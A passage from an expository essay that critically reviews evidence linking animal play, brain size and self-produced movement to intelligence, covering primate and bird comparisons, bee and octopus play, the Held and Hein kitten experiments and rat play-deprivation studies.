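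On this evidence, the common statement that larger-brained species play more holds for orders of mammals but not for the species within them. This is a problem for the idea that play and intelligence directly drive each other, since a large-brained monkey should then play more than its smaller-brained relative. Fifteen orders also provide at most fourteen evolutionary splits to compare, all of them ancient. Orders differ in diet, lifespan, group size and much else, and any of these could produce the link between brain size and play.

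Pellis and Iwaniuk offered two explanations. One is that brain size and play have no causal connection, and larger-brained animals tend to have other traits that make play likely. The other is that the measurements are too crude. "Play" lumps together several behaviours with different causes, and different parts of the brain have grown in different lineages, which total brain size doesn't show. If the second explanation is right, researchers should find clearer links when they compare one kind of play with one part of the brain.

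### Parts of the primate brain

In *Brain system size and adult–adult play in primates*, Pellis and Iwaniuk (2002) tested whether the size of two parts of the brain predicts how common play fighting is among adults of a species, correcting for shared ancestry. The size of the cortex outside its visual areas did not predict it. The size of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, predicted play fighting during courtship and mating, but not in other settings. If play mainly reflected intelligence, we would expect the cortex to be the better predictor, because it contributes far more to reasoning than the amygdala does.

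In *The coevolution of play and the cortico-cerebellar system in primates* (2017), Kerney, Smaers and colleagues found a link between play and the brain that Pellis and Iwaniuk had not found earlier. Kerney's team compared the percentage of time each species spends playing with the relative sizes of brain areas that work together to plan and carry out complex behaviour. They used two areas with other functions as controls. The R² values below give the share of the variation in play time that each area accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

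| Part of the brain | R² with time spent playing |
|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex (planning and control) | 0.743 |
| Other association areas of the cortex (combining information) | 0.717 |
| Posterior cerebellum (sequences of thought and action) | 0.835 |
| Primary visual cortex (control) | 0.035 |
| Medial anterior cerebellum (control, basic movement) | 0.003 |

We would expect this pattern if play were connected with intelligence, but it comes from only eight species. The play times were averages across ages and sexes, and the original field reports defined play differently and varied in whether they studied wild or captive animals. Misjudging one or two species could change the result.

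Kerney and colleagues corrected for ancestry with a method that estimates from the data how strongly related species resemble each other and adjusts for it. For the areas linked with play, the estimate was zero, so the method made no correction and gave the same result as an ordinary regression. The true value may be zero, but eight species are too few to estimate it well.

They also used older ratings of how often adults play with each other, available for twelve species. Where adult play was common, the prefrontal cortex was between 1.5 and 9 times as large as predicted for a species without it, which is a very wide range. The posterior cerebellum, the single area most strongly linked with play time, showed no difference.

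Lewis's doctoral thesis, *A comparative analysis of play behaviour in primates and carnivores* (2003), casts some doubt on how specific the pattern is. Lewis found that social play in primates correlated with the size of the neocortex and cerebellum, but also with the size of the visual cortex, the amygdala and even the medulla, which controls functions such as breathing. Lewis's result may differ because it concerns only social play. But if play correlates with the size of many brain parts, its link with the planning areas is less informative.

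Kerney and colleagues cite an analysis by Montgomery that compared the behaviour of eleven primate species rather than their brains. Montgomery found that the more playful species more often used tools, extracted hidden food, invented new behaviours and deceived each other. These behaviours are closer to what people mean by "smarter" than any measurement of brain tissue, though this analysis also covers few species.

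### Birds that play and birds that use tools

Birds are a useful second case because they evolved large brains separately from mammals. *Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass* (Kaplan, 2020) compared 35 Australian bird species that play with 42 that have no record of play. The brains of the species that play weighed 7.3 grams on average, compared with 3.6 grams for the others, although the two groups had similar body weights (about 380 and 400 grams). Relative brain size was greatest in species that play socially, smaller in those that play only alone or with objects, and smallest in those that do not play.

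The 26 species that use tools had about the same relative brain size as the 48 that do not, although many people would consider tool use a better sign of intelligence than play. Kaplan suggests that earlier researchers may have linked brain size to tool use when the link was actually with play, since many of the tool users they tested also play.

However, Kaplan used t-tests and analyses of variance, which treat every species as a separate case, and the paper describes no correction for ancestry. Of the 27 playing species that Kaplan lists by name, 18 are parrots or cockatoos. Six of these belong to the genus *Cacatua* and another four are rosellas, so the sample resembles the imaginary island.

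Kaplan also analysed parrots separately from the other birds, and reports that players had larger relative brains in both groups. This would partly substitute for a correction, but the figures are inconsistent. Kaplan's measure is the logarithm of brain mass divided by the logarithm of body mass. It averages 0.28 for all players, but 0.33 for the parrots among them and 1.22 for the rest, and an overall average cannot be lower than both group averages. A ratio above 1 would also mean that the brain was heavier than the bird. The pooled difference in brain mass is probably real, but we can't tell from this paper how much of it is due to play and how much to the players being parrots.

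In another bird study, which tested problem solving directly, Alice Auersperg and colleagues gave objects to three species of parrot and three of corvid, the crow family. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026) report in *Development of cognition in corvids* that combining objects in play, for example by putting one inside another, was associated with better problem solving and a better grasp of how physical things work.

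The birds' play also resembled each species' behaviour in the wild. Ravens, which hide food, mostly hid the objects. New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools, mostly poked and inserted them. Although ravens belong to the same genus as the crows, the distantly related Goffin's cockatoos were closest to the crows in how they combined objects. *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, a study of whether parrots will work for food they could have without effort, also summarises the comparison as showing that ecology explained object play better than ancestry did.

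Play and problem solving may be linked partly because a bird that habitually pokes one thing into another has an advantage in puzzles that require poking, even if it isn't cleverer in general. Goffin's cockatoos are harder to explain this way. In captivity they open complicated locks about as well as chimpanzees do, according to Kaplan, and some make tools, but researchers who watched them in the wild saw no tool use. Their play therefore can't be practice for using tools in the wild, and may reflect a more general ability to learn about objects.

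Evidence from grey parrots goes against a link between object play and intelligence. They play comparatively little with objects, but Miller and colleagues found that young grey parrots learn to keep track of hidden objects at about the same rate as most corvids, relative to the age at which each species leaves the nest.

### Adults that play

Cordoni, Pirarba and colleagues (2022) note in *Adult–adult play in captive lowland gorillas* that young primates of most species play with each other, but adults play together in only about half of them. The best recent evidence suggests that adult play depends more on how the animals treat each other than on how intelligent they are.

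In *Despotism trumps phylogeny in explaining suppression of play among adults*, Francesconi, Gamba and colleagues (2026) compared 37 primate species. According to the University of Pisa's *There’s no room for joking in authoritarian societies*, they classified each species' social style, from tolerant to despotic, by its grooming, how the animals make up after fights, and how rigid the hierarchy is. Adults played in over 90 per cent of the tolerant species and rarely or never in the most despotic. Neither female body mass nor the size difference between the sexes predicted adult play.

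Adult Tonkean macaques play more than adult Japanese macaques, and more often in groups of three or more, although the two species are close relatives. *Differences in play can illuminate differences in affiliation* describes Japanese macaques as despotic, with a large gap in power between high and low ranks, while among Tonkean macaques rank matters little and unrelated animals are often friendly.

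The paper's title slightly overstates the result. Even after Francesconi and colleagues allowed for social style, closely related species resembled each other in whether adults played, so ancestry still mattered. They also did not report brain size among their predictors, so the study does not show that tolerance matters more than intelligence. They suspect that play and tolerance reinforce each other, in which case despotism would be partly a result of too little play. But the study does show that a species' score for adult play can depend heavily on social style, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. This may be one reason why earlier comparisons of brain size and adult play among primates found so little connection.

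### Bees and octopuses

Even insects may play. For *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) connected a nest to a feeding area with a clear path. They put nine loose wooden balls on one side of the path and nine balls stuck to the floor on the other. Over 18 days, 45 bees left the path and rolled balls 910 times in total, and one bee did it 117 times. The balls never provided food, and the bees never tried to feed from them, mate with them or sting them.

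In another test, 42 bees walked to their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, and only one of the colours ever came with balls. When later given a choice between the two chambers, both now empty, the bees tended to choose the colour that had come with balls. So they seem to have found rolling the balls rewarding in itself. As in many mammals, the young did more of it. Of the bees that were at most three days old at the start, 11 of 13 rolled balls, compared with 14 of 33 that were at least ten days old. Ball rolling meets all of Burghardt's conditions for play.

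The bees did not roll the balls any faster with experience. Galpayage Dona and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the bees were playing rather than working towards a goal. It also means the experiment gives no evidence that the play taught them anything, although rolling might still improve some other skill, such as handling flowers.

Octopuses are a different sort of exception, since they have large brains but few of the other traits that biologists associate with play. They live alone and lack the sheltered youth of a young mammal. Toomey's *“She’s Bouncing the Ball!” On the Uncanny Way Octopuses Play* describes one of the first reports of octopus play, from the Seattle Aquarium in 1997, in which an octopus played with a floating pill bottle by squirting water from its funnel.

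Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006), in *When do octopuses play?*, then gave Lego objects to 14 common octopuses on seven days in a row. Nine of them did something that looked like play, mostly from the third day to the sixth, after they had explored the objects and got used to them. Hunger, sex and age made no significant difference, so these octopuses did not show the usual decline in play from youth to adulthood. Researchers had already reported play in several species of cephalopod, the group that includes octopuses and squid, and *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) has since added another.

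Kuba and colleagues think it highly unlikely that octopuses and vertebrates inherited play from a common ancestor. If they are right, octopuses are one of the rare independent cases in which a large brain and play evolved together. Bumblebees, however, play without having large brains. A bee rolling a ball is much simpler than a raven inventing a game, so intelligence may be linked to how complex an animal's play is rather than whether it plays at all. Most studies score that complexity crudely or not at all.

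### Brains, play and long childhoods

Play might build brains, large brains might make play possible, or a long childhood might lead to both. Comparing species can make each explanation more or less plausible.

Van Schaik and colleagues write that in birds and mammals "proper brain development requires play". They cite a finding that primate species whose brains grow more after birth also play more. But if play were a main cause of large brains, closely related species that play more should also have larger brains, and for whole-brain size this is mostly not the case. Experiments that deprive young rats of company or play are a more direct test of whether play builds brains than comparisons between species.

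Bumblebees play, and rats without a cortex still play a great deal, which is a problem for the idea that play needs a large brain. Pellis and Iwaniuk report that removing the cortex of newborn rats changed how they defended themselves in play fights, but not how often they attacked. This fits their proposal that larger-brained species do not necessarily play more, but play more flexibly. From comparing rodents, they concluded that the most complex play fighting needs at least five separate control mechanisms in the brain, and that species differ in how many they have. They predicted that larger-brained species have more, but in 2004 they did not have the data to test this.

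A growing brain uses a lot of energy well before it can help the animal find food, so van Schaik and colleagues argue that large brains could evolve only where parents supplied that energy. They cite a study of 1,176 bird species in which the length of time that parents feed their young evolved together with brain size. Once the researchers accounted for feeding time, most of the other traits that had seemed to go with large brains, such as living in big groups, practically stopped predicting brain size. The link between play and brain size could weaken in the same way, because young animals that parents feed and guard for months have time to play whether or not playing makes them cleverer. Kaplan's birds fit this account, since the social players lived for 47 years on average and the other species for less than 20, and some cockatoos take up to seven years to become sexually mature.

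This account doesn't fit all the evidence. Octopuses play without parental care. Lewis found that species born at a more developed stage, whose brains have relatively less growing left to do after birth, play more than species born helpless. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that van Schaik and colleagues cite. Lewis's explanation was that these animals need play more because they have less time to finish developing their brains.

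A long childhood still seems the most likely reason for much of the link in mammals and birds, because the link is clearest between orders, which differ greatly in how long they care for their young. A proper test would analyse play, brain size and length of parental care together in a few hundred species, which none of the comparisons above did. If childhood does account for the link, play did not make these animals clever, and the link lends little support to the claim that intelligence needs a body.

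Brains, childhoods and habits of play evolved together, so comparing species can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Experimenters can come closer by comparing animals of the same species and age, as Held and Hein did with kittens.

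## Experiments on self-produced movement in kittens

Held proposed that an animal must move itself to learn how its movements change what it sees. If he was right, two animals with the same view should learn different things when only one of them controls that view. Held and Hein tested this prediction in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963) by pairing each active kitten with a *yoked control*, a kitten that received the same stimulation without causing it.

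### One kitten walks and the other rides

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in darkness until one kitten of each pair was strong enough to pull the other. The other two pairs had seen patterns before the experiment, but only while in holders that stopped them from walking.

For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair wore a harness at one end of a pivoted beam, and its partner sat in a small basket at the other end. Vertical stripes covered the walls around them. Whenever the active kitten walked or turned, the mechanism moved the basket in the same way, so both kittens had much the same view. The carried kitten could move its head and legs, but its leg movements did not move the basket.

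Each pair continued until the active kitten began to stretch out its paws when somebody lowered it towards a surface, as a normal kitten does before it touches down. Held and Hein then tested both kittens on the *visual cliff*, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk had introduced a few years earlier. It is a sheet of glass with a board across the middle. A patterned surface lies just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other, which makes that side look like a drop. The experimenter puts the kitten on the board and notes which side it steps down on.

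The active kittens chose the shallow side in all 120 of their descents, and the carried kittens chose it in 64 of 120. Kittens that ignored depth would choose the shallow side about half the time, and their total would be at least this far from 60 in about half of all such experiments. The carried kittens therefore showed no sign of using depth. Only ten active kittens were tested, which would be a problem if the difference were small, but a kitten choosing at random would choose the shallow side in all twelve of its descents only once in 4,096 times.

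The kittens spent between 9 and 63 hours in the apparatus before the first test, which is 3 to 21 days at three hours a day. Accounts of the experiment often give the time as eight weeks, which would be 168 hours. The shorter time makes the active kittens' success more impressive and the carried kittens' failure less so, because the carried kittens had not had long to learn. Held and Hein also chose the day of the test by the active kitten's progress, so a carried kitten only a few days behind would have counted as a failure.

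Afterwards Held and Hein let the eight carried kittens that had grown up in darkness run free in a lit room for 48 hours, and all eight then behaved normally. Even allowing for sleep, 48 hours of freedom gave them about as much experience as the active kittens had needed. The carried kittens may therefore have learned the skill from the beginning at the normal speed, although people usually describe their recovery as quick.

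Other kittens raised in the dark recovered on a similar timescale. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* describes kittens kept in the dark until they were 27 days old. At first they had no preference for either side of the cliff, but after about a week of light they did as well as kittens raised in the light.

The recovery shows that the hours of riding did no lasting damage and that the kittens could still learn the skill late. It does not show which part of being loose in a lit room they needed, since a kitten there walks, looks around, watches its own paws and has things to interest it.

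### A different experience for each eye

The carried kittens might have failed simply because hours in a basket had made them timid or clumsy, or had taught them not to respond to anything they saw. Hein, Held and Gower (1970) tested this in *Development and Segmentation of Visually Controlled Movement by Selective Exposure During Rearing* by giving the same kitten both kinds of experience. The kitten walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open.

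These kittens passed both the paw test and the visual cliff when they could use the eye that had been open while they walked, but failed both when they had to use the other eye. A timid or clumsy kitten would have failed with either eye, so the explanation has to involve the kittens' earlier experience with each eye.

Hein and colleagues also let some kittens ride first and walk later. These kittens needed significantly more hours of walking before they stretched out their paws than kittens that had walked from the start, so riding first delayed this skill. A carried kitten sees no change when it moves its legs, and sees the scene move when it has done nothing. The kittens that rode first may have learned that their movements and their view are unrelated, and then had to unlearn this.

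The skills were also separate from one another. In 1967 Hein and Held reared kittens that could not see their own paws. When lowered towards a surface, these kittens put out their paws but could not aim them accurately, though they used their eyes well to walk around. In the 1970 experiments, Hein and colleagues let kittens see their limbs with only one eye, and the kittens could aim only with that eye.

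### Walking without moving the eyes

In *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments*, a progress report to the US Office of Naval Research, Hein (1980) described kittens that walked freely in the light but did not learn to use their eyes, which suggests that walking is not enough to teach this skill. Hein had cut the nerves to the muscles of one eye and sewn the other eye shut, so the kittens could not move the only eye they saw with.

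In five of the kittens the nerves grew back. For 12 weeks these kittens bumped into things on an obstacle course and missed a platform when it was not straight ahead. Then the eye began to move again, and a week later they ran the course without collisions. In four others Hein cut the nerves in a way that prevented regrowth. These kittens had not learned to guide their movements by sight after a month, or when retested after a year.

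The operation also enlarged the pupil and blurred nearby objects, so poor focus might have caused the kittens' failure to learn. Hein gave four more kittens drops that caused the same blur but left the eye free to move, and they learned within a week. Cats that had learned to guide themselves by sight before the operation could still do it afterwards, so a kitten needs eye movements to learn the skill but not to use it.

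This is better evidence that movement is necessary than the 1963 experiment, because the kittens had a year to find another way of learning and didn't. However, the movement was of the eye, which is very different from the running and grabbing that people usually mean when they write about embodiment.

When Hein let kittens walk with both eyes open, one mobile and one not, the immobile eye acquired the skill too. It did not when the two eyes were open on alternate days, so to learn, it had to see the same things at the same time as the mobile eye. Hein suspected that the immobile eye alone lacked information about where it was pointing, which the mobile eye could supply for both.

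### Kittens that learned without walking

Held believed that the same mechanism lets kittens learn to see and human adults adjust to prisms, so the failures to repeat his prism experiments also counted against his explanation of the kitten results. Another of those experiments, by Held and Rekosh in 1963, used prisms that made straight lines look curved. The surroundings contained only scattered spots, so there were no visible lines to reveal the distortion. People who walked around adjusted to the prisms, but people who rode the same route in a wheelchair or cart adjusted much less.

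Gyr, Willey and Henry (1979), in *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space*, repeated part of this experiment and did not get the effect. They tried one of Held and Rekosh's prism positions and another that they thought should have worked better. They suggested that attention might explain the discrepancy and, more drastically, that researchers might need to re-examine the evidence that movement shapes perception at all. By then most specialists had concluded that moving oneself helps people adjust but isn't essential (the facilitating claim).

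The kitten experiment was also difficult to repeat, but its basic result did not disappear. In *At 27 days the active animals were significantly better*, a set of research notes from the 1960s, Walk recorded an advantage for active kittens on the first test. Walk doubted the explanation, though, because a kitten in a basket that circles past the same stripes for three hours has little reason to look at them. In *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens*, Walk, Shepherd and Miller (1988) therefore tried to make riding, or just sitting, more interesting.

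Walk and colleagues put some kittens in a stationary cart, where they watched toy cars race around a track. Other kittens could drive their cart by raising their heads, which closed a small switch. None of them could walk. Both groups later distinguished the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side, while kittens that had as much light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Walk and colleagues concluded that the kittens carried passively in the 1963 experiment had probably failed because they weren't paying attention.

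The kittens with the toy cars are the more informative of the two groups. They learned depth without controlling the cars or the cart, so controlling their own travel was not necessary. But as Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, they could still move their heads and eyes, and they may have learned depth from how the view shifted when they did. A kitten that turns its head to follow a car is acting and paying attention at once. Walk and colleagues played down the head movements, although the kittens made them very often. Hein's results with immobilised eyes suggest that attention without eye movement would not have been enough, which is a reason to take the head movements more seriously.

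Attention can also explain the experiment in which kittens used one eye while walking and the other while riding, because a kitten may have looked around while it walked and stopped looking while it rode. A yoked control ensures that both animals have the same scene in front of them, but not that both look at it. Human babies seem to behave similarly. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, most young babies look at nothing in particular when carried and consistently look straight ahead only when they move themselves.

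Control may matter more in some tasks than in others. In Held and Mikaelian's 1964 experiment, people wearing prisms did not adjust to them while pushing their own wheelchairs, even though they chose where to go. Walk's kittens did learn from a cart that they controlled. Both results can be right, because the adults had to change a lifelong habit of walking towards things, while the kittens had no habit to change.

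### Missing control or scrambled feedback

Later experiments on mice led Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, to conclude that the visual cortex needs a link between movement and what the eyes see to develop normally. In a normal mouse, some cells there respond strongly if the scene suddenly stops while the mouse is still running, as one would expect if the brain were subtracting a prediction based on an efference copy from what the eyes see.

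Widmer, O'Toole and Keller (2022), in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, report that this response is absent in mice that grow up without the link, and appears after their first normal experience of it. They kept mice in darkness until the age of 32 days, then let them run through a virtual corridor that moved past as they ran. On one side of the brain, they had already disabled a receptor in the visual cortex that nerve cells use to strengthen their connections. After six two-hour sessions, the response to a sudden stop was weaker on that side than on the other, and similar to that of mice that had never had the link. Disabling the receptor in adult mice that had grown up in normal light made no difference. So the visual cortex itself appears to learn, during an animal's first experience of moving and seeing, what the animal should see as it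 moves.

The results in mice support Held's general idea, but the mouse experiment has the same weakness as the one with kittens. In the study behind Attinger's conclusion, one mouse's running determined what both mice saw, while the other mouse could still move in its own way. Froese and Ortiz-Garin object that the second mouse both lost control of the scene and received feedback that made no sense, so the experiment can't show which of these impaired its vision. The carried kittens could also move their legs, and the view did not follow.

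To separate the two, Froese and Ortiz-Garin fixed two hand-held devices to one sliding bar. The strength of each device's vibration depended on how near an object was. Two blindfolded people held one device each. One moved the bar, and the other let the bar move their hand, so that both felt the same vibrations with the same arm movements at the same time. They then judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider.

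Across 35 pairs, the experiment found no evidence that the person who moved the bar did better. Several participants said they used strategies that did not depend on sensing where the objects were, which weakens the result. The participants were also adults who had been moving all their lives, so the experiment cannot show what a newborn needs. It does suggest that an observer may lose little when the feedback remains consistent.

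### What the kittens show about intelligence

Recent papers on AI still cite the 1963 experiment, often for claims it cannot support. *A call for embodied AI* (2024) presents it as evidence that embodied interaction is vital in shaping cognitive abilities. *Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025) uses it to question whether animals have any internal representations that are independent of action.

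But Held and Hein tested whether a kitten put out its paws and avoided a drop, not whether it could remember where food was, work out how to open a box or learn an unfamiliar task. The carried kittens may have seen depth as well as their partners did and lacked only the connection between seeing and moving. Froese and Ortiz-Garin mention this possibility, and the experiment cannot exclude it.

Visual abilities also develop at different times, so failure on one test is a poor guide to the rest. MacNeill, Myatt and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, kept kittens in the dark until they were six weeks old. Within a day of first seeing light, the kittens followed moving objects with their gaze and struck at them. Yet for the first day or two they seemed blind when they had to choose a surface to step onto, and their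 eyesight took about three months to become as sharp as is normal for their age.

The experiment that gave each eye a different experience is the clearest reason not to generalise to intelligence. Those kittens had the skill when one eye was open and lacked it when the other was, but general intelligence would not depend on which eye was open. The kittens learned by walking how to use a particular eye to guide particular movements, and they had to learn separately how to aim a paw.

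The carried kitten is also a poor model of a machine that learns from recordings. It expected its legs to work, got misleading feedback from them, and may have been bored. A program that learns from video has none of these problems. Even *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025), which uses the kittens to argue that robots should learn by acting rather than from stored data, concedes that such data may include the motor commands that produced the recorded movement, information the carried kitten never had.

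The kitten experiments do support the narrower claim that an animal deprived of normal vision needs some activity of its own, at least of its eyes, to learn to steer its body by sight. The eight carried kittens that had grown up in darkness learned to do this within two days of being allowed to move freely. If a body contributed only such specific and quick lessons to intelligence, a system without a body would lack some skills that it has no use for, and would have little difficulty learning them if it were later given a body. Held and Hein did not deprive their kittens of chasing and wrestling with others, which is a much longer part of a young animal's education. Other experimenters have deprived rats of it.

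## Does play make an animal more capable?

Young rats play mainly by fighting. One pounces and tries to nuzzle the other's nape. The other often rolls onto its back, fends off the attacker with its paws and tries to reach the attacker's nape. Play fighting begins at about three weeks of age, peaks between four and five weeks and declines after puberty, at about six weeks. Because this period is so short, researchers can fairly easily deprive a rat of play and see what it lacks as an adult.

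Rats that grow up without normal play with their peers have poorer social and cognitive skills as adults, according to the review *Play fighting and the development of the social brain* (2023), which also describes changes in nerve cells of the prefrontal cortex. If the experimenters deprived the rats of more than play, the other losses could account for some of these effects.

### Taking away play but not company

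The easiest way to stop a young rat from playing is to house it alone, but isolation is stressful and also deprives the rat of the touch, smell and sound of other rats. Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023), in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, point out two more problems with the older experiments. Many researchers kept the rats alone until the adult tests, so a rat might have behaved oddly because it was isolated at the time, not because it had missed out on play when young. Most also tested only one sex, usually males, although young males play more often and more roughly than females in nearly all species that play.

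One way to separate the effects of lost play from those of solitude is to let an isolated rat play with another for an hour a day. If this restores an ability, then 23 hours of solitude a day were not enough to destroy it. But the rat also gets an hour of company, which may explain the benefit instead of play.

Marquardt and colleagues instead put a clear plastic wall with 98 small holes across the middle of the cage. Two siblings, one on each side, could see, hear and smell each other and touch through the holes, but they couldn't wrestle. Other rats lived alone, and a control group lived in ordinary pairs. This lasted from day 26 to day 40 of the rats' lives in one version of the experiment, and from day 21 to day 45 in another. All the rats then lived in pairs until the adult tests.

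The wall is a better design than isolation, but it halved each rat's space and stopped the siblings from huddling. Contact through the holes may also have partly replaced play, at least for females. When Marquardt and colleagues gave some of the rats a playmate after a week, females that had lived alone made an average of 29.0 playful moves in ten minutes, and those that had lived behind the wall made 12.7. For males the figures were 31.9 and 28.6. This difference between the sexes was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that males miss the wrestling itself.

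### Which abilities suffered

Deprivation had different effects on males and females once they were adults.

| Adult behaviour | Males deprived of play | Females deprived of play |
|---|---|---|
| Mating | Less active | Normal |
| Interest in an unfamiliar rat | Higher, but only after the shorter period behind the wall | Normal |
| Aggression towards an intruder | Higher, clearly so only in males that had lived alone | Not tested |
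| Recognising a rat met half an hour earlier | Normal | Normal |
| Telling a new object from a familiar one | Normal | Normal |
| Anxiety in open spaces | Normal | Normal |

The effect on mating is the most striking, because a male that rarely mates leaves few descendants, but its size is uncertain. Judging from the test statistics for the longer experiment, 7 of 8 control males ejaculated at least once in two meetings with a receptive female, compared with 6 of 10 males from behind the wall and 8 of 13 that had lived alone. Marquardt and colleagues found that both deprived groups fell significantly below the 90 per cent they expected of male rats in general. But if we compare the 23 deprived males directly with the 8 controls, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in six. Several other measures support the finding, since deprived males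 mounted less often in the longer experiment and at a lower rate in the shorter one.

The normal results matter just as much for the question of intelligence. Rats that had never wrestled with another juvenile after weaning remembered objects as well as the others did, though only over a one-hour delay. They moved around more but did not become anxious, contrary to popular accounts such as National Geographic's, which describes play-deprived rats as growing up to be "anxious wrecks".

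A separate experiment tested whether rats would help a sibling by pushing a lever to free it from a box where cold water dripped on it. Over the first six days, rats that lived behind a wall took longer to free their siblings than controls did. Over the next six days there was no difference, although the walled-off rats still lived behind the wall. The evidence is weak because each group had only four or five rats, but if the result is right, the lack of play delayed this skill without preventing it.

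In *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, Achterberg, Biemans and Vanderschuren (2024) used a similar perforated wall to deprive rats of play from day 21 to day 42, and found smaller effects. They tested whether a lack of play worsens the effects of losing a gene that researchers have linked to autism and schizophrenia, and it did not. Deprivation had only modest effects overall, on rats with and without the gene. As adults, deprived rats played as much as the others and did not box or kick more. They spent more time overall sniffing and grooming a partner, but less time sniffing its rear.

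The two studies also found different effects on interest in strangers. Achterberg's deprived rats spent a smaller share of their time near an unfamiliar rat than rats reared in company did. Marquardt's males spent a larger share than normal after the shorter period behind the wall and a normal share after the longer one, which more closely matches the deprivation in Achterberg's study. A lack of play probably changes how rats deal with each other, but the change seems small, and its direction isn't yet predictable.

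### Rigid, or only simpler

Flexibility is closer to what people mean by intelligence than mating is. Researchers often measure it by *reversal learning*. The animal learns that one of two choices brings more reward, the experimenter swaps the two without warning, and the animal has to notice and switch. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2025), a review of play in captive animals, cites an experiment in which rats that had been isolated when young behaved more rigidly after such a swap.

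Bijlsma, Omrani and colleagues (2022), in *Social play behavior is critical for the development of prefrontal inhibitory synapses*, deprived young male rats of play from day 21 to day 42, then housed them with other rats until adulthood. They tested the adult rats on a reversal task in which the better choice was rewarded only some of the time. The deprived rats completed more reversals than the controls but used a simpler strategy.

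A made-up example shows how a simpler strategy can score higher. Suppose the better of two levers gives a reward on 80 per cent of presses, and the experimenter swaps the levers whenever the rat has pressed the better one eight times in a row. A rat that tries the other lever after every unrewarded press will complete a run of eight only if each of its first seven presses is rewarded, which has a probability of 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. A rat that stays with the better lever after an occasional unrewarded press completes the run nearly every time. It will be slower to notice a swap, but it can still finish with more reversals as long as it does notice.

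St John Wallis and colleagues describe the rats deprived of play as persevering with a choice instead of responding to feedback, and interpret this as poorer flexibility. The description of the strategy is fair, but ignoring some feedback is sensible in a noisy task, and these rats scored higher on the test. That makes the result weak evidence that play makes animals more capable. It is safer to conclude that rats without play learn to make decisions differently.

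Bijlsma and colleagues also recorded from slices of the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps an animal switch from one course of action to another. In deprived rats, the recorded cells received weaker inhibitory signals but normal excitatory ones. Weaker inhibition may make it harder to stop doing what used to work.

Rats that played for an hour a day during the three weeks behaved more like controls in the reversal task, but their inhibitory signals stayed as weak as those of fully deprived rats. So the weak signals can't be the whole cause of the unusual strategy. St John Wallis and colleagues suggest that either isolation in general weakened the signals or an hour of play a day was too little for the brain to develop normally.

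### Taking turns

All these experiments compare animals that did and did not play. Another approach is to let every rat play as much as it likes and see whether differences in play matter. *Going Beyond the Dyadic Paradigm* (Ham, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Lethbridge, describes such a study, which Ham published with Andrew Iwaniuk and Sergio Pellis in 2026.

Ham raised 54 male rats in groups of six, in large enclosures with plenty of room to play. When the rats were about five weeks old, Ham filmed them for 20 minutes on three evenings. At 81 days, after a day alone, each rat spent ten minutes with a male it had never met. The encounters began playfully, but 11 of the 54 turned into real fights, all after the first four minutes. Ham called the 11 rats socially incompetent and compared them with 11 cage mates that had not threatened the stranger.

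As juveniles, the two sets of rats had launched about the same number of playful attacks (23.0 and 25.3 per session), and their cage mates had attacked them equally often. They differed in how often they achieved *role reversals*, in which the rat lying on its back reaches the nape of the rat on top, which then has to defend itself. The rats that later became fighters had achieved 4.4 per session, compared with 9.5 for the others.

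The two sets also had different brains. In one layer of the medial prefrontal cortex, the nerve cells of the fighters were 47 per cent longer in total and had two thirds more branches. A young brain normally prunes its branches as it matures, so Ham takes the extra length and branching as a sign of incomplete development. Other experimenters have found the same in rats deprived of play. In *Early-age social play influences rat cognition*, a summary in the journal Lab Animal, Ferreira (2026) concludes that the benefits of play depend on how well the partners regulate it and take turns, as well as on how much they play.

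This conclusion is tentative. In four of the 11 fights the stranger was the aggressor, so some of the "incompetent" rats may have met an aggressive partner. The difference in role reversals was the only significant one among 16 comparisons of juvenile play, although Ham had predicted it. Ham had also predicted that the fighters would have played less, but they had not.

The study also can't show whether taking fewer turns in play when young leads to fights in adulthood, because being bad at reading other rats may cause both. Another chapter of the thesis makes this explanation more plausible. Rats that Ham had isolated as newborns, weeks before they could play, later played less with unfamiliar rats and took fewer turns with them.

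An earlier experiment is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers chose the playmates. Ham, Szabo and colleagues (2024), in *Quality not quantity*, raised rats of one strain either with each other or with partners from a more playful strain. The rats with mismatched partners played less, and their play was poorer. As adults, they had worse social skills and larger, less pruned nerve cells. They had company all along, so solitude can't explain the result. Despite the title, however, the experiment can't separate the effects of quality and quantity, because the mismatched rats' play differed in both. A partner from another strain may also unsettle a rat in ways unrelated to play.

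### Play in the wild

Laboratory rats live in small cages with little to do, which may make play more important to them than to wild animals. Meerkats, small African carnivores that live in groups, are a good test of whether play benefits animals in the wild. They depend on cooperation to survive, and one dominant pair usually does most of the breeding, so a meerkat that learned to fight or make allies by playing would gain a great deal.

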